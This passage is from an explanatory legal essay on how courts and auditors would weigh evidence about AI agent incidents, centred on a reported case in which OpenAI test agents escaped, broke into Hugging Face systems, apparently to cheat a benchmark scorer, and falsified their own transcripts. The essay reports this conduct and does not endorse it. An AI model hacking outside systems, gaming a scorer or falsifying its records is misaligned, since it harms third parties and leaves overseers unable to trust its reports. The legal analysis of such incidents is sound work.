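OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be targeting only OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He told the Associated Press that the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem since July. He said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. Earlier, when the state served its subpoena, he said OpenAI was notifying affected organizations and reviewing its models' activity more broadly.

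He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state, saying the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

OpenAI could build a serious defense on the purpose of the test, which was to find out how dangerous its models were. Testers have to remove some safeguards to measure a model's full ability. If courts treat every failed test as proof of carelessness, developers may test less. Much of the public evidence against OpenAI also comes from its own disclosures, so a company that had investigated less or published less would be harder to sue.

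These are good reasons not to infer a breach from the attack alone, but they don't address every part of the case for one. A company may have good reason to test a model without its usual safeguards and still need to isolate it properly. Publishing a candid report in August does not show that staff acted carefully in June. The reliability of OpenAI's statement about severity depends on how well it has searched its own records, which is itself disputed.

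The comparison with other labs can help either side. It may mean that careful developers also lose control of their agents, because nobody yet knows how to prevent it. If this raises the rate of escapes among compliant developers in the earlier example from 2% to 10%, an escape raises the regulator's probability of a breach only to 18%. But the comparison may also mean that most developers omit the same safeguard. If the regulator thinks 60% of them do, and an escape is still 10 times as likely from a developer in breach as from a compliant one, the probability of a breach after an escape is about 94%.

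Pusateri's statement doesn't show which of these possibilities is true, but records from several labs could. If labs with strong isolation had as many escapes as labs with weak isolation, the incident would be weak evidence against OpenAI. If escapes happened mainly at labs that left out the same affordable precaution, the judge could treat that omission as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* treated missing radios. Bonta's office may be able to make this comparison, since he said in September that it was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

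Other labs' problems do little to rebut the claim about misleading statements. If OpenAI told the public that it watched its tests constantly and it did not, the statement was false regardless of what its rivals were doing.

### When missing records count against a developer

A missing record can also be evidence. Suppose the invented developer has no logs for the week of an escape. If 30% of developers that broke their duty would be missing such logs, compared with 5% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the regulator's probability of a breach rises from 10% to 40%. But if the developer's software deleted the logs because it deletes all logs after 30 days, they would be missing whether or not the developer broke its duty, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 10%.

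When a record is missing, an investigator should first establish that it once existed, or that it would have existed if the developer had done what it claims. The investigator should then find out who could delete it, when it disappeared, and what happened to similar records. A log that disappeared the day after a subpoena, while logs from the weeks on either side survived, is much more suspicious than one that expired on schedule.

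In American courts, the legal duty to preserve records generally begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. A California appeals court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the lawsuit must be probable or likely, not merely possible. Once the duty begins, a company usually has to suspend automatic deletion of relevant records.

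OpenAI's duty to preserve records had very probably begun by July 21, when it announced that its models had attacked another company. Myrow reports that fifteen other states have since demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. Those demands would make a later loss hard to excuse. It is less clear whether the duty had begun by July 6, when OpenAI replaced the package service its agents had broken into. The company says it kept the old service's storage. If that storage is complete, there may be no loss of records to punish.

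#### Federal Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have preserved the record for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting that side present evidence about the loss.

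The harshest sanctions require proof that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Even gross carelessness is not enough. These sanctions include presuming that the lost record was unfavorable to the party (an adverse inference), telling the jury that it may or must presume this, and deciding the whole case against the party.

Google's conduct in the Play Store antitrust litigation shows how intent to withhold evidence can be proved. Google had a duty to preserve relevant internal chats, but it left employees to decide whether to keep certain chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023, a federal judge in California found that Google had intended to keep this evidence from its opponents, and told the jury that they could infer the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google.

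AI agents complicate this rule because they can falsify the records themselves. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts, apparently to fool a benchmark's scorer. If a company let agents edit the only record of what they did, a court might find that it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve records. But an agent's attempt to fool a scorer is not evidence that the company wanted to hide something from a court, so an adverse inference would need other evidence of staff's intent.

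#### California's rules

The state's case against OpenAI is in a California court, so Rule 37(e) does not govern it. Under section 413 of the state's Evidence Code, the judge or jury deciding the facts may consider a party's "willful suppression of evidence". The standard civil jury instruction lets jurors conclude that evidence would have been unfavorable to a party that intentionally concealed or destroyed it. Judges can also sanction a party for misusing discovery, the process in which the parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant records. Sanctions range from fines to treating a disputed fact as proved or ending the case.

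California protects a company from such sanctions if it lost electronic records through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems, unless the circumstances are exceptional. In *Victor Valley*, a school district had let its system automatically record over a video of events that later led to a lawsuit. The court held that the protection does not cover records lost after the duty to preserve them has begun.

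Section 412 of the Evidence Code covers records that still exist. If a party offers weak evidence when it could have produced something stronger, the decider should distrust the weak evidence. For example, if OpenAI still had its monitoring logs but relied at trial on a blog post to show that its monitoring worked in July, the judge would have good reason to discount the post.

### The dispute over the subpoena

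According to Headwaters Wire, California served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office describes the answers to its subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of.

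OpenAI's reply that it briefed the office several times does not directly contradict this, because it could have held helpful meetings and still withheld most of the documents. The subpoena, OpenAI's written objections, and a list of what it delivered would show how much it produced and why it withheld the rest, and reviewing them would not require access to its models.

Even if the state's description is accurate, a sparse response after less than seven weeks is weak evidence that OpenAI broke a safety duty. The company may have been negotiating the scope of the subpoena, protecting trade secrets, or withholding details of unrepaired security flaws that could help attackers. Suppose 80% of companies that had broken their duties would respond this way, compared with 50% of those that had not. The response would then be only 1.6 times as likely from a company that had broken its duties, which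 would raise a 10% probability of a breach to about 15%. A continued refusal after a judge had narrowed the request and protected the trade secrets would be much stronger evidence.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office has said the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and that the full scope is unclear because OpenAI has not answered its questions. Missing answers are a good reason to keep asking, but they do not show that there were more incidents. The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get answers. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of that account private.

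By late November, no court answer from OpenAI and no ruling had been reported. That is unsurprising, because a California defendant normally has 30 days to respond after being served. On November 22, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He has yet to show in court which red flags those were and who at the company saw them.

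## Getting the evidence admitted in American courts

A judge can exclude evidence that would convince an auditor. In American courts, evidence must be relevant and genuine. Evidence that repeats what someone said outside court usually also needs an exception to the hearsay rule, and any expert opinion must be reliable.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is in state court, where the California Evidence Code applies instead of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The federal rules are still the best place to start, because most states modeled their own rules on them.

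Suppose one of the invented developer's models escapes and breaks into another company, which sues the developer for negligence in federal court. The company's lawyers have six items:

- the deployment log, which has no entry for the cyberattack test
- the manager's message telling the team to skip the test
- the developer's published report on the incident
- a report by outside researchers whom the developer invited to investigate
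- a report by the firm that audits the developer
- an analysis in which an AI model read 1,300 agent transcripts and labeled each agent's motive

### Relevance

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, so any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough. The log, the message and the three reports should easily meet this test, because each helps to show what precautions the developer took.

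The AI-generated analysis of the agents' motives may not be relevant. If the dispute is about whether the developer isolated its test machines, it doesn't matter whether the agents were looking for test solutions or information about the scorer. Motive becomes relevant if the developer argues that nobody could have foreseen agents attacking a stranger's servers to cheat on a test.

Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its probative value. Evidence of OpenAI's 80 losses of control would raise this problem in a federal trial. Jurors might mistake them for 80 cyberattacks, or conclude that a company with that record must have been careless this time too, an inference that Rule 404 forbids. A judge would be more likely to admit evidence of earlier escapes by the same route, because it could show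 what OpenAI knew before July.

### How sure the judge must be

The manager's message helps explain the engineer's conduct only if the engineer read it. Under Rule 104(b), the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that she did. A judge who thought there was a 40% chance that she read it could still let the jury see the message.

The judge decides most other preliminary questions under Rule 104(a), such as whether a hearsay exception applies. The judge must find that the necessary facts are more likely than not to be true (a "preponderance of the evidence"). This standard comes from the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Bourjaily v. United States*, not from the text of the rule.

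The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wants to amend both parts. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains why in a May 2026 memorandum, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The first amendment would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a). Without it, many courts left the reliability of expert testimony to juries when judges should have decided it first.

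The second would abolish "conditional relevance", the separate category for evidence whose relevance depends on another fact. The judge would then apply the same test to every question of relevance, asking whether a jury could reasonably find that the item meets Rule 401. The judge could consider the item itself, other evidence, and common knowledge and experience.

Ronald Allen, a law professor who advised the committee, argues that relevance always depends on some other fact. In one of his examples, a prisoner who claimed self-defense wanted to prove that guards had put on leather gloves as they came to his cell. Everyone in that prison town knew that gloves meant a fight. The gloves would be equally good evidence in Chicago, but jurors there would need a witness to explain what they meant. Similarly, a jury may need a witness to explain what a missing log entry means.

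One committee member said she had never seen the current rule cause problems and called the amendment unnecessary. She may be right about the six items here, since a judge would probably let the jury see the manager's message under either wording. The amendment's main benefit would be fewer arguments about which kind of relevance is at issue.

The amendments are open for public comment until February 15, 2027, according to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). The committee has scheduled a hearing for January 11, with a second day on January 28 if needed. The earliest the changes could take effect is December 1, 2028. In *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead*, Berman (2026) expects the concept to disappear.

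### Authenticity

To authenticate an item under Rule 901, the lawyers need only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim it is. An engineer could authenticate the log by describing how the release software writes it and showing that it does so accurately. The manager's account name, the content of his message and the developer's own copy of the chat would normally be enough to authenticate the message.

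Since 2017, parties have been able to authenticate some electronic records with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the log. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which an expert can usually verify by comparing hashes. The other side must get advance notice and a chance to inspect the records. A certificate proves only authenticity, so the developer could still argue that the log is unreliable.

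The transcripts are harder to certify because a certificate under Rule 902(13) has to show that the system produces accurate results, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts. A judge might still admit them under Rule 901 if a witness explained how investigators found the false entries and how common they were. The jury would then decide how far to trust the transcripts.

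The advisory committee has drafted a stricter test, Rule 901(c), for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. A party challenging an item would first need enough evidence for a jury to find it fake. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not genuine. The committee was mainly concerned with fake video and audio, but the draft also covers text, so it could apply to a transcript that an agent had rewritten.

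The committee has not published this draft for comment. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reports that an OpenAI policy adviser at a committee meeting in October doubted there would ever be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images. A false transcript may be easier to expose, because another machine may have recorded the same commands.

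### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered as evidence that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. There are many exceptions, and Rule 801 also exempts some statements entirely.

A log written by software is not hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements made by people. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) to a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically from coordinates. If staff typed the log entries, a party could use Rule 803(6), the exception for records that a business regularly makes and keeps. Rule 803(7) lets a party use a gap in such records to show that something did not happen.

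The manager's message is an instruction, so it doesn't assert that anyone skipped the test. If he had written "we skipped the cyber test" on Thursday, that would be an assertion, but the plaintiff could still use it. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements from the hearsay rule when its opponent offers them, including statements its employees made about their work while employed there. The dismissed engineer can repeat her account under oath in court, but a letter she wrote after leaving would not count as the developer's statement.

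The same rule lets the plaintiff use the developer's published incident report, but the developer normally cannot use the report to prove that it did nothing wrong. The developer might argue that the report is a business record, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), when a railroad offered its train engineer's statement about a collision. The Court saw the statement as preparation for a lawsuit rather than part of running a railroad.

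Under Rule 106, if the plaintiff reads out part of a document, the developer can require the introduction of any other part that in fairness belongs with it, even if that part is hearsay. For example, if the plaintiff in a federal trial about the Hugging Face attack quoted OpenAI's account of the June 27 alert, OpenAI could ask the judge to include its statement that leaders did not understand the significance of the messages.

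#### Outside reports

Rule 803(8) lets a party use factual findings from a legally authorized investigation by a public office. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the families of two Navy pilots sued over a fatal crash, which they blamed on an engine fault. A Navy investigator had concluded that pilot error was the most probable cause. The Supreme Court held that "factual findings" can include such a conclusion if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. To judge trustworthiness, courts consider how promptly the investigators worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they had a motive to favor one side.

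METR and Redwood are private organizations, so their report on the Hugging Face attack would not qualify. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI adopted the findings it used in its own analysis, which would make them OpenAI's statements. For the rest, the plaintiff would have to call the authors as witnesses or rely on Rule 807, a narrow exception for hearsay that is especially trustworthy and more useful than other available evidence. Anything that OpenAI's researchers told the authors is a second layer of hearsay, which needs its own exemption or exception. In a case against OpenAI, the rule on employees' statements would usually provide one.

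A report by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have a better chance of being admitted under Rule 803(8), provided the law authorized the investigation. In *Rainey*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the rule covers legal conclusions, so a court would be more likely to admit a finding that staff ignored an alert than a finding that the developer broke the law.

The audit report is also hearsay if either side offers it to prove that its contents are true. An independent auditor does not speak for the developer, and a developer that publishes an audit because a statute requires it has not necessarily agreed with the findings. The side offering the report might invoke the business records exception because the audit firm writes such reports routinely. But much of the information comes from the developer's staff, and the conclusions need an expert to defend them. The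 simplest solution is to call the auditor as a witness.

An amendment to Rule 801, due to take effect on December 1, 2026 unless Congress intervened, also makes interviews more useful. It lets a party use a witness's earlier contradictory statement as proof of what it says, even if the witness was not under oath. If an engineer tells an auditor that she skipped the test and then denies it at trial, the jury can rely on what she told the auditor.

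The AI-generated analysis probably isn't hearsay, because no person made its statements. The advisory committee agrees, because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. The rule against hearsay therefore does not exclude the analysis, even though the analysis is the hardest piece of evidence to question.

### Expert opinion

Rule 702 governs experts. Since an amendment in December 2023, its text has said that the party offering an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

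- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony has a sufficient basis in facts or data.
- The expert's methods are reliable.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said that judges assessing a method can ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested it, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

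An auditor who sampled 59 releases at random could probably testify about how often staff skipped the test, but one who had only read the company's policies would lack sufficient facts to do so. A court might also exclude METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because they depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating.

The METR team could credibly argue that it saw nearly all the relevant activity, because it traced a random sample of messages to their likely authors. Its labels for the agents' motives would be easier to attack, because an AI model produced them and the team did not check them carefully.

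Under Rule 703, experts can base an opinion on inadmissible material, such as interviews, if others in their field would reasonably do the same. They usually cannot repeat that material to the jury. Rule 1006 lets lawyers use a summary or calculation to show what thousands of admissible records contain, as long as the other side can examine the originals. A count of messages could qualify, but labeling motives takes judgment, so it is much closer to expert opinion.

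The likely results, if the plaintiff offers each item against the developer in federal court:

| Item | Proof that it is genuine | Hearsay | Expert opinion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment log | Engineer's certificate | No, software wrote it | No, but someone may need to explain the gap | Admitted |
| Manager's message | Developer's copy of the chat | No | No | Admitted |
| Developer's incident report | Copy from its website | No, it is the developer's own statement | The usual limits on opinions generally do not apply to a party's own statement | Admitted, perhaps without the list of later improvements |
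| Outside researchers' report | An author's testimony | Yes, except parts the developer adopted | Yes | Mostly excluded, but the authors may testify |
| Audit report | Lead auditor's testimony | Usually yes | Yes | Doubtful alone, but the auditor may testify |
| AI-generated analysis | Testimony from the person who ran it | Probably not | Yes in substance | Uncertain without an expert |

### Improvements after an incident

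After an escape, a developer may add safeguards that would have prevented it. Rule 407 bars the plaintiff from using those changes to prove negligence, other culpable conduct or a product defect. Without this protection, a company might delay repairs because they would look like an admission. Improvements are also weak evidence of earlier carelessness, because careful companies learn from accidents too.

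The plaintiff can use evidence of the improvements for other purposes. If the developer claims that isolating its machines was impossible, the plaintiff can prove that the developer isolated them three weeks later. A judge who is considering an order to improve safeguards also needs to know which ones the developer already has.

Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm at issue. OpenAI replaced its compromised package service on July 6, five days before its agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, so the rule would not exclude evidence of this repair in a case about that break-in. It would cover the safeguards OpenAI added after July 20. Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it, so the rule might exclude an incident report's list of new safeguards but not its account of what went wrong.

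The rule could also affect disputes over the wording of safety frameworks. In *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), a federal appeals court said that a customer could not use an insurer's later rewording of a policy to prove what the old wording meant. If OpenAI rewrites the clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a court that followed *Pastor* would not treat the new text as an admission about the old one.

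### Privilege over incident reports

Privilege and related protections can prevent the plaintiff from obtaining a document at all. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Companies therefore often ask a law firm to hire the investigators after a serious incident.

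A federal court in Virginia rejected this arrangement in 2020, in a lawsuit over a data breach at the bank Capital One. The bank's lawyers had hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. But Mandiant already had a contract with Capital One for the same kind of work, on essentially the same terms, and the bank initially paid Mandiant from a budget for business expenses. About 50 employees, four regulators and an outside accountant received the report. The court ordered Capital One to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit.

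Target had more success in 2015 after its own data breach. It ran one investigation to find out what had happened and a separate one to help its lawyers, and a federal court in Minnesota protected most of the second investigation's documents from disclosure. An AI developer could do the same, but the two investigations would have to be genuinely different.

Facts are never privileged, so an engineer who told a lawyer about the June 27 alert can still be asked in court what she saw. A legally required annual audit is also hard to describe as preparation for a lawsuit.

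A promise of confidentiality does not create a legal privilege, so a party could subpoena METR's private draft, which quotes more of the agents' reasoning than the public report does. A judge could protect any trade secrets in the draft by limiting who may read it.

### The bar on air-accident reports

A federal statute, section 1154(b) of Title 49, bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages over a matter mentioned in the report. This keeps the board out of disputes over who should pay. The statute did not bar the report in *Rainey* because the Navy, not the NTSB, had investigated that crash.

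The bar on admitting NTSB reports covers only the board's own report, which gives its view of the probable cause. NTSB regulations distinguish that report from the factual reports of individual investigators, which courts can admit. Investigators can also testify about what they found, but they can't give expert opinions.

A similar law for AI incidents would let a jury see the timeline of the Hugging Face attack but not an official conclusion about its cause. Staff might speak more openly, but each side would have to pay its own experts to repeat the neutral investigators' analysis, which a small company suing a large developer might not be able to afford.

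The NTSB statute applies to lawsuits for damages, so a law copied from it might not cover a suit in which an attorney general seeks penalties and a court order, as California's attorney general has done. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but this does not stop a court from admitting them as evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707 on AI output

Suppose the plaintiff calls a technician instead of an expert, and he describes giving the transcripts to an AI model and printing its answer. He doesn't know whether the answer is right. Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because he gives no opinion of his own. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) reports that such output usually has to pass only the tests of relevance and authenticity.

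The advisory committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. The rule required "machine-generated evidence" to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony when given by a person. It exempted simple instruments such as thermometers. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the deadline, 3 gave unqualified support, 27 supported the rule with changes and 27 opposed it.

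#### Arguments for and against

Supporters of the rule say AI analysis already appears in court without an expert to explain it. A federal public defender told the committee that her colleagues were seeing this in criminal cases. Some critics feared the rule would encourage the practice, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

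The Department of Justice would prefer no rule, arguing that the problem has not yet appeared in court and that judges can already demand an expert. Other critics objected to the wording. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that any computer printout is literally machine-generated. A trial lawyers' association feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others expected it to favor parties who can afford technical experts, or to give lawyers a new way to delay cases.

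Some people wanted a rule with its own standards for machine evidence. Testimony published by the U.S. Courts argued that Rule 702 is worded for human experts and that judges should not have to translate it for machines. The committee answered that, under such a rule, an expert who relied on AI would face two sets of standards.

The gap is real and likely to come up in incident cases, because both Hugging Face and the METR team relied on AI models for much of their analysis. But a careful lawyer would present such work through an expert, so Rule 702 would apply anyway. Rule 707 matters most when a party cannot find an expert willing to defend the output or hopes to avoid cross-examination.

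#### The redraft

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule but redrafted it for further study. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires advance notice. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The expert would have to satisfy the judge but would not necessarily testify before the jury.

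The draft's explanatory note lists questions for judges to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system on similar material, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether someone can reproduce the output. The METR team's motive labels would be hard to defend on the first question. To address this, two people could label a random sample of transcripts by hand, without seeing the model's labels, and report how often the model's labels differed from theirs.

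The committee heard from technical experts and lawyers in Boston on October 15. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On November 3, Overley (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. If the committee does publish a draft rule in the summer of 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest under the usual timetable.

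#### Logs and transcripts

An ordinary log would fall outside the redrafted rule because the entry for 14:02 records an event, and a person who reported the same event would not be giving an expert opinion. The committee's discussion of phones supports this reading. A copy of a phone's contents might need no expert, but an AI tool's conclusion about which contact mattered most should face a reliability test.

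An AI monitor's alert, by contrast, may label an agent's action as serious misbehavior. If the plaintiff offers that label to prove that the action was misbehavior, the rule would probably apply, because the label works like an expert's opinion. The rule would probably not apply if the plaintiff used the alert only to show that staff had received a warning.

A model's transcript would not fall under the rule merely because AI produced it. A command that an agent ran is part of the incident itself, so the rule would not cover it. The same goes for written reasoning that the plaintiff offers to show what the agent was trying to do. But if the agent wrote that a server had a particular security flaw, and the plaintiff offered that sentence to prove the flaw existed, the rule should apply, because a human witness would need expertise to say the same thing.

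### California's Evidence Code

The California Evidence Code covers the same subjects, with differences that could matter in the state's case against OpenAI:

| Subject | Federal rule | California rule | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Rule 401: a fact that matters to the case | Section 210: a *disputed* fact that matters to the case | Evidence of the release time is irrelevant if both sides agree on it |
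| Unfair prejudice | Rule 403 | Section 352, a very similar test | Less important where a judge decides without a jury |
| Later improvements | Rule 407: covers negligence, culpable conduct and product defects | Section 1151: mentions only negligence and culpable conduct | The state could argue that some of its claims require neither |
| Business records | Rule 803(6): covers opinions; the opponent must show that the record is untrustworthy | Section 1271: covers acts, conditions and events; the party offering the record must show that it is trustworthy | An auditor's conclusions are harder to admit |
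| Public records | Rule 803(8): covers findings from official investigations | Section 1280: covers a public employee's record made at or near the time of the event | An official report written months later is harder to admit |

Logs should be at least as easy to use. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that images and data generated automatically by a red-light camera were not hearsay, because no person had made a statement. Under the state's Evidence Code, courts also presume that a printout accurately represents the data in the computer unless the other side produces evidence that it does not.

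Employees' messages can be harder to use in California court than in federal court, because California has no general hearsay exemption for what employees say about their work. The state must usually show that the speaker had authority to speak for the company on the subject, which a senior executive may have and an on-call engineer probably does not. An engineer's message that "the agents have a route into the network" might therefore be inadmissible to prove that the route existed. The state could still use it to show what the engineer knew on June 27, because that purpose does not depend on whether the message was true. OpenAI's published report should be admissible against the company because the company authorized it.

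California courts decide whether to admit expert testimony under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) instead of *Daubert*. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, claimed that a failed clinical trial had cost it up to $1.2 billion in profits. Its expert reached that figure by comparing Sargon with the largest companies in the industry, although its annual profit had been about $100,000. The state's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. Under *Sargon*, judges must exclude opinions that are speculative, rest on material an expert could not reasonably use, or do not follow from the material the expert relies on.

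California courts also require that the relevant scientific community generally accept a new scientific technique (*People v. Kelly*, 1976), whereas general acceptance is only one consideration under *Daubert*. Illinois and New York state courts use a similar test. A judge who treated AI labeling of agents' motives as a new scientific technique might exclude it, because researchers have not agreed on a reliable way to do it.

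If the state called a METR investigator as an expert, *People v. Sanchez* (2016) would also limit the testimony. Under that decision, an expert cannot present case-specific hearsay, such as what an OpenAI researcher said in an interview, as fact unless other admissible evidence proves it or a hearsay exception applies. The investigator could explain how agents used the message board, but the state would probably need to question the OpenAI researcher directly about what staff had known.

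## How much proof each forum requires

Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the invented developer's staff skipped the cyberattack test. A civil court should find that they skipped it, but a criminal jury should acquit. An auditor might decline to give an opinion. These results depend on the standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence has to be, and the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is too weak.

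| Forum | Who must prove it | What they must show | How convincingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit opinion | Nobody formally; the developer supplies evidence and the auditor tests it | Compliance with the framework in all material respects | For reasonable assurance, well enough to make a wrong opinion unlikely |
| US civil penalty or nuisance suit | The state | Every element of the violation | More likely than not |
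| Preliminary injunction (Florida) | The party that wants the order | Irreparable harm with no other adequate remedy, likely success at trial, a favorable balance of harms, and no damage to the public interest | A substantial likelihood of success |
| Judicial review of an agency's finding | The party challenging the finding | That the agency's record does not adequately support it | The court upholds a finding that a reasonable person could have reached |
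| Criminal charge | The prosecutor | Every element, usually including a guilty state of mind | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| EU fine under the AI Act | The European Commission | A breach, committed intentionally or negligently | No figure; in competition cases, precise and consistent evidence that supports a firm conviction |

### Where the thresholds come from

The standards differ mainly because mistakes have different costs. Let F be the cost of wrongly finding against a defendant, M the cost of wrongly clearing one, and p the probability that the defendant broke the rule. Finding against the defendant has the lower expected cost when:

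p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly holding a party liable is as bad as wrongly clearing it, the threshold for proof is 50%, the usual civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The law sets no percentage for reasonable doubt, but federal judges who answered a 1982 survey by the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff put it at about 90% on average.

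California's Evidence Code applies the civil standard unless another law provides otherwise, and SB 53 does not. The attorney general could therefore win a $1 million penalty with evidence that makes a violation 51% likely, but would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. A company that a developer's agents had attacked could sue for damages under the same standard, but it would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud to win punitive damages.

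#### Audits

If a developer withholds its logs, an auditor can qualify the opinion or decline to give one, so missing evidence usually counts against the developer. A court has to reach a conclusion, and missing evidence there usually counts against the state unless the judge draws an adverse inference.

An auditor who is 80% sure that the developer ran every required test should not give a favorable opinion with reasonable assurance. On the same evidence, the state would lose a lawsuit alleging that the developer skipped tests, because a violation is only 20% likely. An auditor's refusal to give a favorable opinion is therefore not a finding of breach.

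#### Judicial review

New York's new AI office will be able to impose its $1,000 daily penalty after a hearing. A developer that challenges the penalty in court will normally have to show that the office lacked "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion. This is a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. If a reasonable official could have decided either way, the judge upholds the office's decision.

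A ruling that upholds an agency's finding is weaker evidence of a violation than a trial verdict. The reviewing judge also normally considers only the evidence the agency had, so a developer that withholds a helpful log from the hearing may be unable to use it later.

#### Criminal charges

SB 53 creates no crime, but prosecutors can use other laws. Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists the records the state wanted, including charts showing who OpenAI's managers were on three dates. Such charts could help prosecutors identify who was responsible for a decision, but they don't show what those people knew.

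A large company's knowledge is hard to prove when no single employee knew all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Under that approach, a prosecutor could combine the warnings that different OpenAI staff saw in May, June and July 2026. Other courts have been reluctant to establish a company's intent this way.

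California's standard criminal jury instruction also limits how jurors may use circumstantial evidence. If they can reasonably draw two conclusions from it, one pointing to guilt and the other to innocence, they must accept the one that points to innocence. A gap in the release log would therefore not be enough to prove that staff skipped a test if jurors could reasonably conclude that staff ran it by hand.

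### Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development

A judge who rules on a preliminary injunction has to act before anyone has proved the case. Judge Richard Posner expressed the problem as a formula in a 1986 appeal, *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*. The judge should grant the order if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. If Hp is five times Hd, the formula supports an order even when P is only 30%. Florida's courts would still refuse one, because they separately require a substantial likelihood of success.

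On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The order would bar the company from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or misrepresenting its safety.

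The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed on June 1. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

#### What Florida may not have to prove

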